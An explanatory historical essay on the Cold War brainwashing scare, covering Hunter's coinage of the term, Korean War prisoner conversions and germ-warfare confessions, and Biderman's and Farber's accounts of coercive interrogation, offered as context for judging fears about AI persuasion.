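# Lessons from the Cold War brainwashing panic for judging fears of AI persuasion

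## What was brainwashing, and why was it feared?

Brainwashing is the supposed power to replace a person's beliefs against their will. The word entered English in September 1950, when the American journalist Edward Hunter used it in a newspaper article about Communist China. Within three years, brainwashing had become a common explanation for events that baffled people in the West. Old revolutionaries and a Catholic cardinal had confessed to crimes in open court, and captured American soldiers had denounced their own country. Many Americans concluded that Communist states had learned to take over minds.

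People now ask whether artificial intelligence systems that talk with millions of people could similarly change what those people believe without their real consent. The Cold War fear is worth revisiting because researchers had an unusual chance to check it. Psychiatrists and psychologists interviewed the supposed victims, the CIA spent years trying to build the supposed weapon, and part of the record is now public. The case can show how capable people misjudged a danger of this kind, but it isn't evidence of how persuasive an AI system is, because it concerns prisoners rather than software.

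### The terms

Several different things went under the one name in the 1950s, and it helps to separate them before the story starts.

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, as when a tenant argues her neighbours into signing a petition. Coercion is getting someone to act by force or threat, as when a landlord hints that anyone who refuses to sign will lose their flat. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or getting around their judgement, and it can look exactly like honest persuasion from outside. A car dealer who points to a car's low mileage persuades the buyer honestly if the figure is true, but manipulates her if he has wound back the odometer.

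Compliance means doing or saying what someone demands, with or without believing it. Conversion is a change of belief that lasts after the pressure ends. A boy who apologises to his sister while his father stands over him has complied. We can only tell whether he is sorry later, once his father has left the room.

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs among everyone exposed, not only among the cases that attract notice. If a gym displays photographs of six members who lost a lot of weight, passers-by learn little about their own chances unless they also know how many people joined. Risk calibration is matching the strength of a fear, and of the response to it, to the evidence. This does not always mean worrying less, since a householder on a flood plain who goes without insurance because the river has not flooded for ten years is calm but badly calibrated.

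### How the fear formed

Communist show trials produced puzzling confessions before the word "brainwashing" was in use. In the Moscow trials of the later 1930s, veteran Bolsheviks pleaded guilty to long lists of improbable offences against the revolution to which they had given their lives. In 1949 the Hungarian government tried Cardinal József Mindszenty, the head of the Catholic Church in Hungary, who confessed to treason he had apparently not committed. In *The Search for the Manchurian Candidate*, a history of the CIA's behavioural research, Marks (1979) describes Mindszenty's glazed look in court and cites an internal CIA memorandum that attributed the confession to "some unknown force", possibly hypnosis. In the summer of 1949 the agency's head of scientific intelligence travelled to Western Europe to find out what the Soviets were doing. By April 1950 the CIA had its own interrogation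 project.

Outsiders saw Mindszenty, a hardened man, say incredible things in a flat voice. Because the result was so strange, they assumed the cause must be strange too, and overlooked the possibility that ordinary ill-treatment, kept up for long enough out of sight, might produce the same scene. Nor could anyone in the courtroom tell whether he believed what he was saying. His confession was evidence that he had complied, but to judge whether he had been converted, his audience would have had to observe him again after his release, and they had no chance to do so.

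Hunter supplied the name. He had worked on newspapers in China in the 1920s and returned to Asia as a roving correspondent after the Second World War. He described how he came across the term in a session with congressional staff, transcribed in the House Committee on Un-American Activities' *Communist Psychological Warfare (Brainwashing)* (1958). In Hong Kong he interviewed people who had fled the mainland. One of them, a schoolteacher, gave him the uneasy feeling that he had written the story down before; years earlier, a professor who had escaped from Leningrad had told him much the same. He found the same phrases and the same "discussion meetings" in diaries taken from dead guerrillas in Malaya, and heard them again at the trials of terrorists in Indochina. Then a young man who had come out of China on a mission used the words *hsi nao*, "wash brain". When Hunter stopped him, the young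 man laughed and explained that it was just something relatives and close friends said when one of them spoke out of line: "Watch out, you'll get your brains washed."

By Hunter's account, the phrase began as a private joke about the government. Later writers disagree about what the original Chinese meant. Marks says it had no political meaning, while the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Brainwashing* entry treats it as an ideological term for correcting a person's attitudes. The joke was about a real programme, thought reform, in which the Chinese Communists used confession, criticism and group study to try to remake people's political beliefs. Thought reform was under way in schools and workplaces across the country, and it was the subject of Hunter's article in the *Miami News* that September and of his book *Brain-Washing in Red China* the following year.

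The similarities he noticed were probably real too, since the movements he was comparing shared a doctrine and a way of running meetings, but they do not show that the method worked. Many of his informants were refugees who had sat through the meetings and then fled. The schoolteacher had welcomed the Red Army and helped it take his city before he changed his mind. Accounts from people who escaped are almost useless as evidence of how often thought reform produced lasting believers, and if anything they suggest that it failed to.

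During the Korean War, which began in June 1950, the word came to be applied to American soldiers as well as Chinese civilians. Williams (2019), in *On ‘modified human agents’*, doubts that it would have caught on without the scandals over prisoners of war. Captured airmen confessed to waging germ warfare, and in 1953 a small group of prisoners refused to come home. Newspapers widely reported that the men had undergone sophisticated techniques based on Pavlov's science, like those that had supposedly broken Mindszenty. Each case made the others seem more credible, though nobody had established that such techniques were used in any of them.

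The historian Daniel Pick, in *The history of brainwashing*, suggests that many readers were ready to believe reports of brainwashing because similar ideas were already familiar. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) and George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949) had depicted whole societies in mental captivity. Nazi Germany had recently tried to organise every part of a nation's life around one creed, with alarming success. Surgeons were making grand claims for lobotomy, and electric-shock treatment was in the news, so the idea that a doctor could alter a mind by working on the brain was no longer confined to horror films. Readers also had little experience of their own to check the reports against, because brainwashing happened far away, to strangers, behind closed borders. Holmes (2017), in *Brainwashing the cybernetic spectator*, cites a 1962 observation by Albert Biderman, a social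 psychologist who studied returned prisoners for the Air Force. Biderman noted that brainwashing, unlike most subjects social scientists deal with, was not one on which every journalist felt himself an expert.

Political disagreement did little to check the fear either. According to Marks, conservative spokesmen tended to portray brainwashing as a satanic mystery, while liberals preferred to think it relied on a technique that objective research would uncover. Both sides assumed the Communists had a power to brainwash people, and disagreed about what kind of power it was.

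In April 1953 Allen Dulles, the new director of the CIA, gave the fear official backing in a speech on what he called "brain warfare". Marks quotes him complaining that the West had trouble getting the details because there were few survivors and "we have no human guinea pigs to try these extraordinary techniques". Dulles took for granted that the techniques existed and were extraordinary. But a CIA security document of 1952 had called the data on Soviet programmes "extremely poor" and traced it to second- and third-hand rumour, though Marks notes that its author had a grudge against the rival office that collected the data. Dulles's listeners knew nothing of this and would reasonably have assumed that his claims were based on intelligence. That same month he authorised MKUltra, the CIA's secret programme of research on controlling behaviour.

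### Hunter and American intelligence

Some later writers treat the whole scare as a CIA invention, with Hunter as the agent who planted it. Part of this is documented. Hunter told the House Committee on Un-American Activities that he had served as a propaganda specialist covering China, Burma and India in the Office of Strategic Services, the wartime forerunner of the CIA. He called it a sabbatical of about two years from journalism. A year later, he told a Senate subcommittee that he had served longer, from about the time of Pearl Harbor until the organisation closed. A CIA file also contains a personal history statement by Hunter, which shows some tie to the agency itself.

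Marks goes further and calls him a CIA propaganda operator who worked under cover as a journalist. Pick says more cautiously that he had worked with the CIA after the war, and Holmes calls him simply an American journalist. Writers in other fields have come to treat the strong version as fact. *Psychedelics as Tools for Belief Transmission*, a paper on hallucinogens and religious ritual, describes him in passing as an "undercover intelligence agent". It seems likely enough that he had a working relationship with the agency, but the separate claim that it commissioned the 1950 article, or gave him the word, remains an allegation.

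Even if it were true, it would not mean the fear was faked. CIA officials were worrying about Mindszenty in secret memoranda more than a year before Hunter's article appeared, and these were probably not written as propaganda. Marks describes Dulles encouraging his propaganda staff to exploit the lurid version of brainwashing while pressing scientists, almost frantically, to tell him how it was done.

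### The claim in four parts

Hunter used the word "brainwashing" for nearly everything he disliked. By 1958 he was telling Congress that Communist psychological warfare was already succeeding inside the United States, and his evidence ranged from university professors who valued objectivity to personnel departments that hired men who "get along". That claim is too broad to test. The popular belief about prisoners is narrower and has four parts: that the Communists had a new scientific technique, that it worked on almost anyone, that it changed belief as well as behaviour, and that the change lasted. Some of these parts could be true and others false. A method could be centuries old and still have terrible effects, or it could make nearly every prisoner sign a confession without changing what any of them believed.

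The novelty of brainwashing was usually credited to Ivan Pavlov, the Russian physiologist who showed that a dog repeatedly given food along with a signal will come to salivate at the signal alone. In Hunter's retelling, the signals were coloured lights, and the animal broke down when the experimenter switched them round. He said Soviet leaders had extended these experiments to people, and that the result differed from all earlier propaganda as an aeroplane differs from a cannon. He never explained how conditioning that makes a dog salivate could change a person's politics. The ingredients he listed were hunger, fatigue, tenseness, threats and violence, with drugs and hypnotism added in the more intense cases. Jailers had long used most of these. He answered that no single ingredient amounted to brainwashing, any more than an apple amounts to a pie. That is a fair point, but it also meant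 he could tell any investigator who found only hunger and threats that they had missed how the ingredients were combined. Elsewhere, as Pick notes, Hunter dropped the laboratory language and called the process "more akin to witchcraft". Useful evidence on these claims would be a plain description of what the captors did and who trained them.

On the second part, Hunter made sweeping claims. He wrote that brainwashing would make people respond to a central authority "exactly as bees in a hive", and that its victim, in a passage Marks quotes, "ultimately becomes a robot for the Communist manipulator". But he also told the House Committee on Un-American Activities that interrogators in Korea depended first of all on screening to find the prisoners most likely to give way, and he subtitled his second book *The Story of Men Who Defied It*. The captors would not have needed screening if the technique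 worked on anyone. Settling the point requires a base rate, the number who gave way out of all the men the captors worked on, and examples of broken prisoners can't provide that.

It is harder to establish whether prisoners' beliefs changed, because beliefs can't be observed directly. Hunter wrote that the victim would "come to believe what did not happen actually had happened", and this frightened people more than forced signatures did. His testimony was again milder than his writing. He said the Communists had been trying to use the American prisoners, not to make true Communists of them. He also remarked that people terrorised by earlier regimes often did not change their minds but only acted as if they had, "which had the same result". That may be true for a propagandist who only needs a prisoner to make a broadcast, but finding out whether a government can change what people believe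 requires distinguishing belief from acting. The way to do that is to talk to prisoners once they have nothing to fear from their answers.

The last part, permanence, made brainwashing a domestic fear, because if the effect lasted, any man who came back from a camp might still be brainwashed. The Army and the Air Force took the possibility seriously enough to commission psychiatrists and psychologists to examine the prisoners as they returned. According to Holmes, they wanted to know what had happened in the camps and whether the men were now a threat to American society.

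## Did the camps in Korea convert American prisoners?

As far as anyone can tell, the camps converted hardly any American prisoners. When the war ended, 21 of them refused to go home, about one in 200 of those who had the choice. Far more had helped their captors, for instance by signing a petition or reading a statement over the radio, but most did so without coming to believe in Communism.

### The 21 who stayed

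*Former American Prisoners of War (POWs)*, a report for the Department of Veterans Affairs (Klein, Wells and Somers, 2005), counts 7,140 Americans captured in Korea. Of these, 2,701 died in captivity, 4,418 returned and 21 refused to return. Excluding the dead, who never had the choice, the base rate of refusal is 21 out of 4,439, or 0.47 per cent. Other tallies differ by a few dozen men, too few to move the rate from about half of one per cent. *The Code of Conduct*, a Naval War College thesis (Wolters, 1971), gives 7,190 captured and 2,730 dead, and the National Archives' *Military Records* page lists 4,447 former prisoners.

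In June 1953 the two sides agreed not to force any prisoner to go home and to give anyone who refused 90 days in a neutral compound near Panmunjom to change his mind. Twenty-three Americans refused at first. Two of them, Claude Batchelor and Edward Dickenson, changed their minds, returned, and went to prison after courts martial. Adding them to the 21 who still refused raises the refusal rate only to 0.52 per cent.

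Refusing to go home is an imperfect sign of conversion, since a man could stay for reasons that had little to do with doctrine, and a sincere convert could go home. Clarence Adams, a black soldier from Memphis, said he stayed because of racial discrimination in the United States. He had also taken classes in Communist theory in the camps and lectured to other prisoners, so the Army would probably have prosecuted him if he had returned. Conviction, grievance and self-protection all gave him reason to stay, and it is hard to say how much each counted. Edgar Schein, a psychologist who interviewed returning prisoners for the Army, suggests in *Roles—Not Rules—for the POW* (1963) that guilt may explain some of the refusals. He describes captors telling a man who had already cooperated that his own country would treat him as a criminal, so he might as well stay. Batchelor and Dickenson's prison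 terms suggest that this warning was realistic.

Most of the 21 did not stay in China long. According to Klein and colleagues, one man remained there, one died and 19 left. Ten were back in the United States by the end of 1958. The Army had given all 21 dishonourable discharges, which unintentionally put them beyond the reach of a court martial. When three came home together in July 1955, the authorities arrested them and then had to let them go. Aaron Wilson, who had never got beyond the eighth grade, returned in 1956 and later flew an American flag from an 18-foot pole in his front yard.

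A few may have been converts in the strict sense. James Veneris worked in a steel mill, put up posters during the Cultural Revolution and became a dedicated Communist. He visited the United States in 1976 but went back to China, where he is buried. Richard Gordon returned to America in 1958 and reportedly still supported Communism. Adams stayed until 1966, and during the Vietnam War he made broadcasts urging black American soldiers to go home and fight for equality. But even if all 21 had been lifelong believers, a method that wins over one man in 200 is far from the irresistible weapon Hunter described.

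### How the camps worked

*Brainwashing* (Schein, 1960) gives the fullest account of the programme. Many American soldiers expected to be tortured or killed if captured. Instead, Chinese troops held out a hand and told them, "Congratulations, you have been liberated." The troops then explained what they called the lenient policy, which held that prisoners were misguided men whom capitalists had tricked into fighting. The Chinese would treat them as brothers if they were willing to study and show their sincerity by cooperating, but anyone who refused could expect harsh treatment and might never go home.

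Most of the men were captured in the winter of 1950–51, and more than 40 per cent of the prisoners died in the first six months, when food was short, medical care was poor and they had little protection from the cold. The Chinese blamed these conditions on American bombing of their supply lines and were always sympathetic, which made it harder for the prisoners to unite in hating them. They also gave more food and medicine to men who cooperated. So before any serious teaching began, the survivors had learned that cooperation could keep them alive and that their captors were willing to let them die.

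In the spring of 1951 the Chinese moved the prisoners to permanent camps along the Yalu River. Conditions improved sharply, but the captors began to break up the prisoners' organisation. They removed the officers first and later the sergeants, and put squads under the lowest-ranking men or those who would cooperate. The guards usually found and removed any new leaders too. They banned any activity they had not organised, including religious services. Informers reported on private conversations, and the Chinese let the prisoners know it, so nobody could be sure of his best friend. An interrogator might show a man some military information in a fellow prisoner's handwriting without mentioning that the other man had perhaps only copied it from a manual the Chinese already had.

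Prisoners had to attend daily lectures and the group discussions that followed, watched by Chinese political staff or cooperative prisoners. Much of the teaching was bad propaganda. One lecturer told his audience that in America "very few of you own your own cars". Appeals for peace worked better because many of the men were unsure why they were in Korea. Interrogators also made prisoners write autobiographies and blamed the American system for each misfortune in their lives. Schein thought this appealed to drifters and to men who had enlisted because they had failed at everything else.

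Criticism and self-criticism were central to thought reform in China. When the Chinese tried this method on groups of American prisoners, it became a mockery, so they used it on individuals instead. A new prisoner would sign a long list of camp rules. Months later, the commandant might accuse him of spitting in a forbidden place and offer to spare him serious punishment if he confessed in front of his company. The prisoner could usually use enough slang to make fun of the procedure, but his friends still saw him humiliate himself.

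Written concessions often started small. According to the blog Global Dashboard, the Chinese would get a prisoner to admit that America had faults, then to write and sign a list of them, then to share the list in a discussion session or a broadcast. The Chinese awarded food for essays in the camp newspaper, and the most pro-Communist essay always won. Prisoners found that their letters home got through only if they contained peace propaganda. Those who cooperated could become "progressives", who wore a peace dove in the lapel and could move about more freely. "Reactionaries" did hard labour in separate compounds, and the guards sometimes backed up their threats with a mock execution.

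These methods required no new science. Schein thought the supposed connection with Pavlov very doubtful. He noted that Soviet interrogators isolated a prisoner to get a confession for a public trial, whereas the Chinese surrounded him with other people to reform him. He concluded that the methods were not "diabolical, new, or irresistible". But he thought the Chinese were skilled at breaking up the prisoners as a group, and he later called their approach to managing large numbers of captives novel.

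The captors seem to have given up on conversion early. Chinese political officers had expected to find fellow proletarians whom Wall Street had deceived, but many of the Americans rallied around the Ku Klux Klan to resist them, according to Qu's history dissertation, *A Cold Conflict amid a Hot War* (2023). Qu argues that the Chinese recognised in 1951 that indoctrination was futile and turned to other ways of controlling the camps, such as making prisoners police one another. The low conversion rate therefore reflects less than three years of determined effort. But the Chinese eased off because the effort was failing, and political officers had every reason to report success to their superiors if they could.

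### What the interviewers found

Schein was a research psychologist at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research when the prisoners came out in 1953. *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961) describes how intelligence officers, psychiatrists and psychologists met the men at Inchon, in Tokyo and on the ships taking them home. The Army wanted a psychiatrist to interview each man before he reached the United States. Schein had come to give psychological tests, but there was little time for them, so he used the interviews to work out how the camps had operated, and published his analysis in 1956. He concluded that the Chinese had been good at controlling the prisoners but bad at changing their politics. In his 1960 paper he wrote that there was "virtually none" of the ideological conversion people had feared.

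Schein and his colleagues did find withdrawal. Most of the men had kept to themselves and cooperated as much as they had to to survive, while trying not to give the Chinese useful propaganda. After their release they seemed emotionally flat and unwilling to get involved with other people, and some took weeks or months to feel comfortable in close relationships again. Schein thought isolation also explained much of the collaboration, because a man who dared not ask a friend's advice could easily misjudge how signing something or making a broadcast would look to outsiders.

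The share of prisoners who collaborated depends almost entirely on what counts as collaboration. Schein reports estimates from 10 to 70 per cent and calls them meaningless, because the men themselves often could not tell what counted. The most cited figure from Julius Segal's 1956 study for the Army is that 15 per cent cooperated unduly, but that depends on how much cooperation one thinks is excusable in a hungry man under threat. Wolters repeats a claim that nearly a third collaborated as informers or propagandists. The Air Force researcher Albert Biderman challenged that figure in a book that Time's *Collaboration in Korea* summarises. He found that most of the supposed collaboration was trivial or unavoidable, such as writing home on the only paper available, which had doves of peace printed on it. He also found that some of the worst cases were men who had resisted hardest and eventually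 broke under the punishment they received for it.

A committee of the Secretary of Defense made a much stricter count. According to *Barbed Wire Command*, an article on the legal duties of senior prisoners, the committee found that only 192 of the 4,428 returned men, about one in 23, could be charged with serious misconduct. It pointed out that by the FBI's count, one American in 15 had a record of alleged misconduct of some kind. But none of these numbers measures belief. A sincere Communist might have done nothing chargeable, and a man who informed on his friends for extra food may have despised his captors.

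The interviews may have missed some converts. The men were talking to their own military, with intelligence officers among the questioners, and some could expect prosecution. Anyone who still had Communist sympathies had a strong motive to hide them and to say he had acted under duress. The researchers were certainly looking for converts, though, and Schein recalls that he and his colleagues worried that the Chinese had won over many soldiers. There was also no comparison group of Americans who had gone through the same hunger, cold and fear without the lectures, so researchers cannot separate the effect of the teaching from that of the ordeal.

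I would trust the interviews less if they were the only evidence. The refusals at Panmunjom don't depend on what anyone told an Army psychiatrist, and the Chinese officers Qu studied had the opposite incentive from the prisoners.

### Western civilians in Chinese prisons

A small group of civilians had a much harsher experience. The Chinese had arrested several hundred Western missionaries, businessmen, doctors and students on the mainland. Some of those who reached Hong Kong from 1953 onwards told reporters that they had been spies and had deserved their sentences, though there was no evidence that they had spied. Schein and colleagues thought these cases came closer than any soldier's to what Hunter had meant by brainwashing.

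In the most thorough prisons, the newcomer joined a cell of Chinese prisoners who were further along in their own reform and had a duty to bring him up to their level. They shouted at him, humiliated him and sometimes beat him, around the clock, for weeks or months. If he was in manacles, he needed their help to eat. Only a sincere confession would satisfy them, and at first he had no idea what to confess. Schein believed the change began when the prisoner saw that his cellmates meant what they said, and started to judge his own past by their standards. He might decide that his innocent letters about a trip through farming country had given economic information to the enemy. Schein called this persuasion of people who cannot leave "coercive persuasion."

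The process changed some people's beliefs, but this was rare. Schein estimated that perhaps no more than 50 Westerners went through all of it, and almost all the successful cases came from one prison in Peking. He and his colleagues interviewed 15 Americans three to five years after the experience. They chose people who had felt its full force, whether or not they had given in. Of those who had come out sounding like converts, several now wondered how they could have believed such things, others wavered between the two sides, and several still thought they had been guilty. A sample chosen this way can't be used to estimate a success rate, but it shows that a forced change of belief could outlast prison in a few people.

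The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton also started with returned servicemen, in 1953. For *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he interviewed 25 Westerners who had been in Chinese prisons and 15 Chinese who had been through thought reform. According to a review by Barnabas Ministry, he held the interviews in Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955 and followed up many of the subjects in 1958. Lifton sorted the Westerners' responses into the obviously confused, the apparent converts and the apparent resisters. He was sensible to write "apparent", because what people said on crossing the border was a poor guide to what they would think a few years later.

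### Thought reform in China

Schein argued that a new belief was more likely to last if it fitted a person's other values and the people around them supported it. An American prisoner who half accepted the Communist account of the war was going back to a country where almost nobody shared it. Chinese citizens could not leave the country to reconsider. A schoolteacher in Shanghai faced pressure from colleagues, neighbours, newspapers and the radio, with no set end.

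In China, study groups of 10 to 12 people met in villages, schools, factories and farms. Members could raise doubts about the official view, and leaders expected them to, but everyone else then had to argue for it until the group agreed. Citizens also had to report one another's deviations. Anyone who wanted some standing in the new society had to take part, and Schein compared the process to an initiation rite. The message was also more persuasive to people in China than to the American prisoners, who knew from life at home how many of their neighbours had cars. Many Chinese peasants had real grievances against landlords, and the promise to rebuild the country appealed to serious young people.

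Visitors to China were struck by how alike everyone sounded, but it is hard to know how much people believed what they said. When Mao invited criticism in his Hundred Flowers speech, he got a burst of it. Defectors said people took part in study groups without conviction. *Adjustment of Chinese Soldiers to the Communist Demand for Ideological Participation* (Kirkpatrick and Uliassi, 1959) drew on interviews with 43 Chinese soldiers whom United Nations forces had captured. The project's researchers had found no relation between how well a soldier had adapted to the system and how loyal he was to it. Some of the men sympathised with the regime and some did not, and Kirkpatrick and Uliassi reminded readers that people in general can "speak without believing".

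More than 14,000 soldiers from the Communist side refused to go home after the war, many of whom had earlier fought for the Chinese Nationalists. Their refusal isn't clean evidence that thought reform failed, because the Americans had been running their own indoctrination programme in the camps that held them, and Qu describes the American methods of control as crude violence. Schein judged that the effects of thought reform inside China were uneven and varied with the skill of the people in charge. Outsiders could not check whether it had converted people who still had to live under it.

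## Why did captured airmen confess to germ warfare?

Captured airmen confessed because their captors controlled everything around them for months and eased their misery only when they moved towards a confession. Hinkle and Wolff (1956), in *Communist Interrogation and Indoctrination of "Enemies of the State"*, report that interrogators in North Korea pressed 78 American aviators to admit to germ warfare and that 38 confessed. Williams puts the number at 36. By either count, nearly half confessed, whereas only one prisoner in 200 refused to go home.

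### A false charge

On 22 February 1952 North Korea's foreign minister accused the United States of dropping insects infected with plague, cholera and other diseases. China repeated the charge the same day and soon said American aircraft were attacking Chinese territory too. Millions of people around the world marched in protest. A captured airman who said he had dropped the germs was therefore very valuable to his captors.

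*China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (Leitenberg, 2016) sets out the evidence that the charge was false. The only germ weapon the United States had produced during the war was wheat rust, meant for Soviet crops, and nobody accused the United States of using it. The country had no germ weapon for use against people until the end of 1954. China and North Korea turned down repeated offers of an investigation by the World Health Organization and the Red Cross. Wu Zhili, who ran the health division of the Chinese forces in Korea, wrote in a memoir that his laboratory had found no dangerous bacteria on the insects that troops reported in the snow. When Wu told his commander, Peng Dehuai called him an American agent but let him keep his job. In May 1953, two months after Stalin's death, the Soviet leadership told Mao that the accusations "were fictitious".

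A sceptic can doubt the Soviet papers because they came out through an intermediary in 1998, and Wu's memoir because it appeared only after his death. Their agreement with each other and with the record of what American laboratories could make is much harder to explain away. China and North Korea still maintain the germ warfare charge, as do a few Western writers. CounterPunch (2021) argues for it from messages that American intelligence intercepted, and Truthout's *Suppressing US War Crimes* treats Wu's memoir as suspect.

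### Colonel Schwable

Frank Schwable was the most prominent airman to confess. TIME's *The Dreadful Dilemma* describes him as a brave and cool officer with 23 years as a Marine aviator, who had commanded a night-fighter squadron in the Second World War. He was chief of staff of the First Marine Aircraft Wing when the Chinese shot him down on 8 July 1952. His account is in one of the sworn statements that the American delegation sent to the United Nations (1953).

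For two months his captors hardly mentioned germs, and he laughed when one of them asked what he thought of germ warfare. In September they moved him to a lean-to of sticks and mud in a remote valley, where he had a space of three feet by seven. They told him he had one last problem to clear up before he could join other prisoners in a better camp, and left him for a week or so to guess what it was. Guards woke him at least once an hour at night by shining a flashlight in his eyes. By day they made him sit on the floor, and eventually his back hurt too much for him to sit still for more than 15 minutes. As winter came on, his knuckles became frostbitten and the ink froze on his pen. The camp commander told him that unless he cleared up the problem he would never leave the valley, "not even after the peace is signed".

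Schwable gave in at the end of November, but the Chinese then kept him busy until late February with rewrites, a sound recording and a film. One night they marched him through the snow to a tribunal, where an officer shouted that his dates and places were wrong and told him to go away and think. He made up a new date and place that he could easily remember, and these turned out to be acceptable.

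He had good reason to stress his hardships when he wrote this, because a court martial could have used the statement against him. He went before a court of inquiry, and the authorities dropped the case in 1954. But he volunteered details that weakened his excuse. He wrote that nobody had directly threatened him with violence and that the Chinese had never starved him, though the food was sometimes miserably short.

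Air Force Colonel Andrew Evans held out longer. In May 1953, after his captors threatened to execute him within 24 hours, he refused to sign and begged them to go ahead. In August, about three weeks after the armistice, they told him that the war was over and that all the other prisoners had confessed and gone home. They played him a recording of a confession by an officer whose courage he admired, and he broke down. Evans then wrote that two-thirds of all air operations in Korea had involved germ warfare. His captors saw that this was absurd and gave him a typed statement to copy instead. Moscow had told Mao three months earlier that the charge was false.

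### Biderman's eight methods

The Air Force interviewed its returning men at length. *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (Biderman, 1957) reports on the 235 whom the Chinese sent back, 15 of them two years after the rest. About half had directly experienced attempts to extort a false confession, a looser measure than Hinkle and Wolff's count of 78. Biderman notes that only a few men went through the full procedure, probably because the Chinese were short of time and trained interrogators.

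Albert Biderman sorted the pressures on the captured airmen into eight methods. He was trying to explain their confessions, but American interrogators later used his list as a guide. The examples below come from the airmen's sworn statements.

| Biderman's method | Example | Effect on the prisoner |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Schwable spent 14 months in solitary confinement, apart from moves between camps | Loses the support of comrades and comes to depend on the interrogator |
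| Monopolisation of perception | Evans lived in windowless cubicles with the door shut | Can think of little except his predicament |
| Induced debilitation and exhaustion | Evans twice went a week or more with almost no sleep | Has less strength to resist |
| Threats | Interrogators threatened the family of Lieutenant John Quinn, whose wife was pregnant | Becomes anxious and despairing |
| Occasional indulgences | An interrogator took Major Roy Bley for walks and promised him books and letters | Has a reason to comply, and cannot get used to hardship |
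| Demonstrating omnipotence | Interrogators told Colonel Walker Mahurin that they already knew everything he had done | Concludes that resistance is futile |
| Degradation | Guards kept Schwable filthy and made him relieve himself in front of women | Loses more self-respect by holding out than by giving in |
| Enforcing trivial demands | Schwable had to write all day for three weeks, on subjects such as his flight training 21 years earlier | Gets into the habit of obeying |

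Biderman deliberately left physical torture off the list. Many of the men had suffered violence, but it was rarely part of a planned effort to get a confession, and when interrogators did use it for that purpose, they were especially likely to fail. The fear of violence was more useful to them than violence itself. Their most effective form of torture was making a man stand or sit at attention, in one extreme case day and night for a week with only brief rests.

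Forced standing had several advantages over beating. When an interrogator hits a prisoner, the prisoner can see who is hurting him and resolve to endure it. A man standing at attention feels pain from his own legs and must keep deciding whether to go on, so he uses up his determination struggling with himself. He also stays on his feet because he assumes that something worse will happen if he sits down, so he credits the interrogator with more power than he may have. According to Biderman, most interrogators could not or would not go much beyond slaps and kicks. Forced standing also let them pretend they treated prisoners humanely, and a released man could truthfully say that nobody had hit him.

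The physical damage was still severe. Hinkle and Wolff, both doctors, wrote that after 18 to 24 hours of continuous standing, fluid collects in the legs, the feet and ankles swell to twice their normal size, and large blisters form and burst. Eventually the kidneys stop producing urine and the prisoner usually becomes delirious. Hinkle and Wolff saw no reason to distinguish forced standing from any other torture.

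Bley, who was shot down with Schwable, went through both kinds of treatment. An interrogator knocked him across the room with a punch and then beat him daily for about ten days, but he did not confess. His captors then put him in an unheated hut in January, made him stand at attention almost every day and stopped him from lying down at night. After about a week, they gave him a 48-hour ultimatum and denied him food and sleep, and he agreed to go along with the lie.

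His case fits Biderman's argument, but the men's refusal to confess may partly have caused the beatings. Interrogators probably beat the most stubborn men hardest, and these men were the least likely to confess under any treatment. Hinkle and Wolff say that resistance provoked some of the brutality. They also found much more brutality in Korea than Biderman did, including mock firing squads and dousings with water in sub-zero weather. They attributed much of it to unsophisticated North Korean interrogators, but the Chinese could be brutal too. A U.S. Marine Corps history of its prisoners records that Chinese soldiers beat Captain Ezell, the last Marine they shot down, and denied him medical care while accusing him of germ warfare.

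### Learning what to confess

Biderman distinguished the interrogators' two tasks. The first was to induce compliance, which meant wearing a man down until he would do as they wanted. The second was to shape that compliance into the particular performance they had in mind. Biderman thought most of the mystery about brainwashing came from misunderstanding this second task.

Interrogators required a prisoner to describe his alleged crimes in detail, treat them as part of a criminal pattern in his life and of a larger political conspiracy, show remorse, and thank his captors for opening his eyes. Signing a short admission was not enough. But the interrogators seldom told him what they required. In Biderman's view, they had to behave as if the crimes were real, which made it hard to coach him openly on what to pretend to remember. So he guessed, and they rejected his guesses until he came close.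 Some men who seemed to be resisting had not worked out what the Chinese wanted, and many found it very satisfying to find out.

The Chinese interrogators' method was an inefficient way to produce propaganda. North Korean interrogators, who had apparently not yet learned the Communist procedure, got false confessions faster. Biderman thought the Chinese could have done the same by wearing men down and then telling them plainly what to write. He also thought the political ranting the Chinese insisted on made the confessions less convincing.

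People often asked Biderman how many men had confessed and how many had resisted, a question he disliked because nearly every case was a mixture. One man might write a confession but refuse to sign it, while another might sign one he had filled with mistakes. Quinn's confession had him dropping bombs from a loaded B-26 at 110 miles an hour, too slow for the aircraft to fly. Biderman placed the possible responses on a scale from complete resistance to complete compliance, where a man believes in his own guilt. Under long and determined pressure, no one remained at or reached either extreme. Even the few who got the full treatment did not behave entirely like the "repentant criminal" the Chinese had in mind.

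### Debility, dependency and dread

In *Brainwashing, Conditioning, and DDD (Debility, Dependency, and Dread)*, Farber, Harlow and West (1957) try to explain why these pressures led to confessions. Debility is the weakness that comes from hunger, tiredness and illness. Dependency arises because the captor controls the prisoner's food, sleep and human contact. Dread is the prisoner's constant fear of pain, death, harm to his family or never going home.

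They argued that occasional relief from this misery, rather than the misery alone, leads a man to confess. Without relief he may sink into apathy, and apathetic men were useless to the Chinese. Relief is an extremely strong reward for someone so miserable, so he tends to repeat whatever he was doing when it came. If relief comes when he talks, he talks more, and if it then comes only when he says something incriminating, he learns to do that.

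Farber and his colleagues thought the prisoner learned more like the animals studied by the American psychologist Edward Thorndike, which learned from the results of their actions, than like Pavlov's dogs. The prisoner had to act to get his reward, whereas Pavlov's dogs got their food whatever they did. Irregular rewards make learning from results more persistent. A gambler will keep feeding a slot machine that pays out now and then, but will soon give up on a vending machine that takes his money. In the same way, unpredictable relief kept the prisoner hoping and trying.

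Imagine a navigator named Harris, captured in October 1952. He spends three weeks alone in an unheated hut, hungry and short of sleep. An officer tells him that he has committed a grave crime and knows very well what it is. Harris says he has no idea, and has to stand at attention all night. At the next interrogation, the officer offers him a comfortable chair, tea and cigarettes, and asks about his parents. Harris has hardly spoken to anyone for three weeks, so he talks for an hour, and that night the guards let him sleep.

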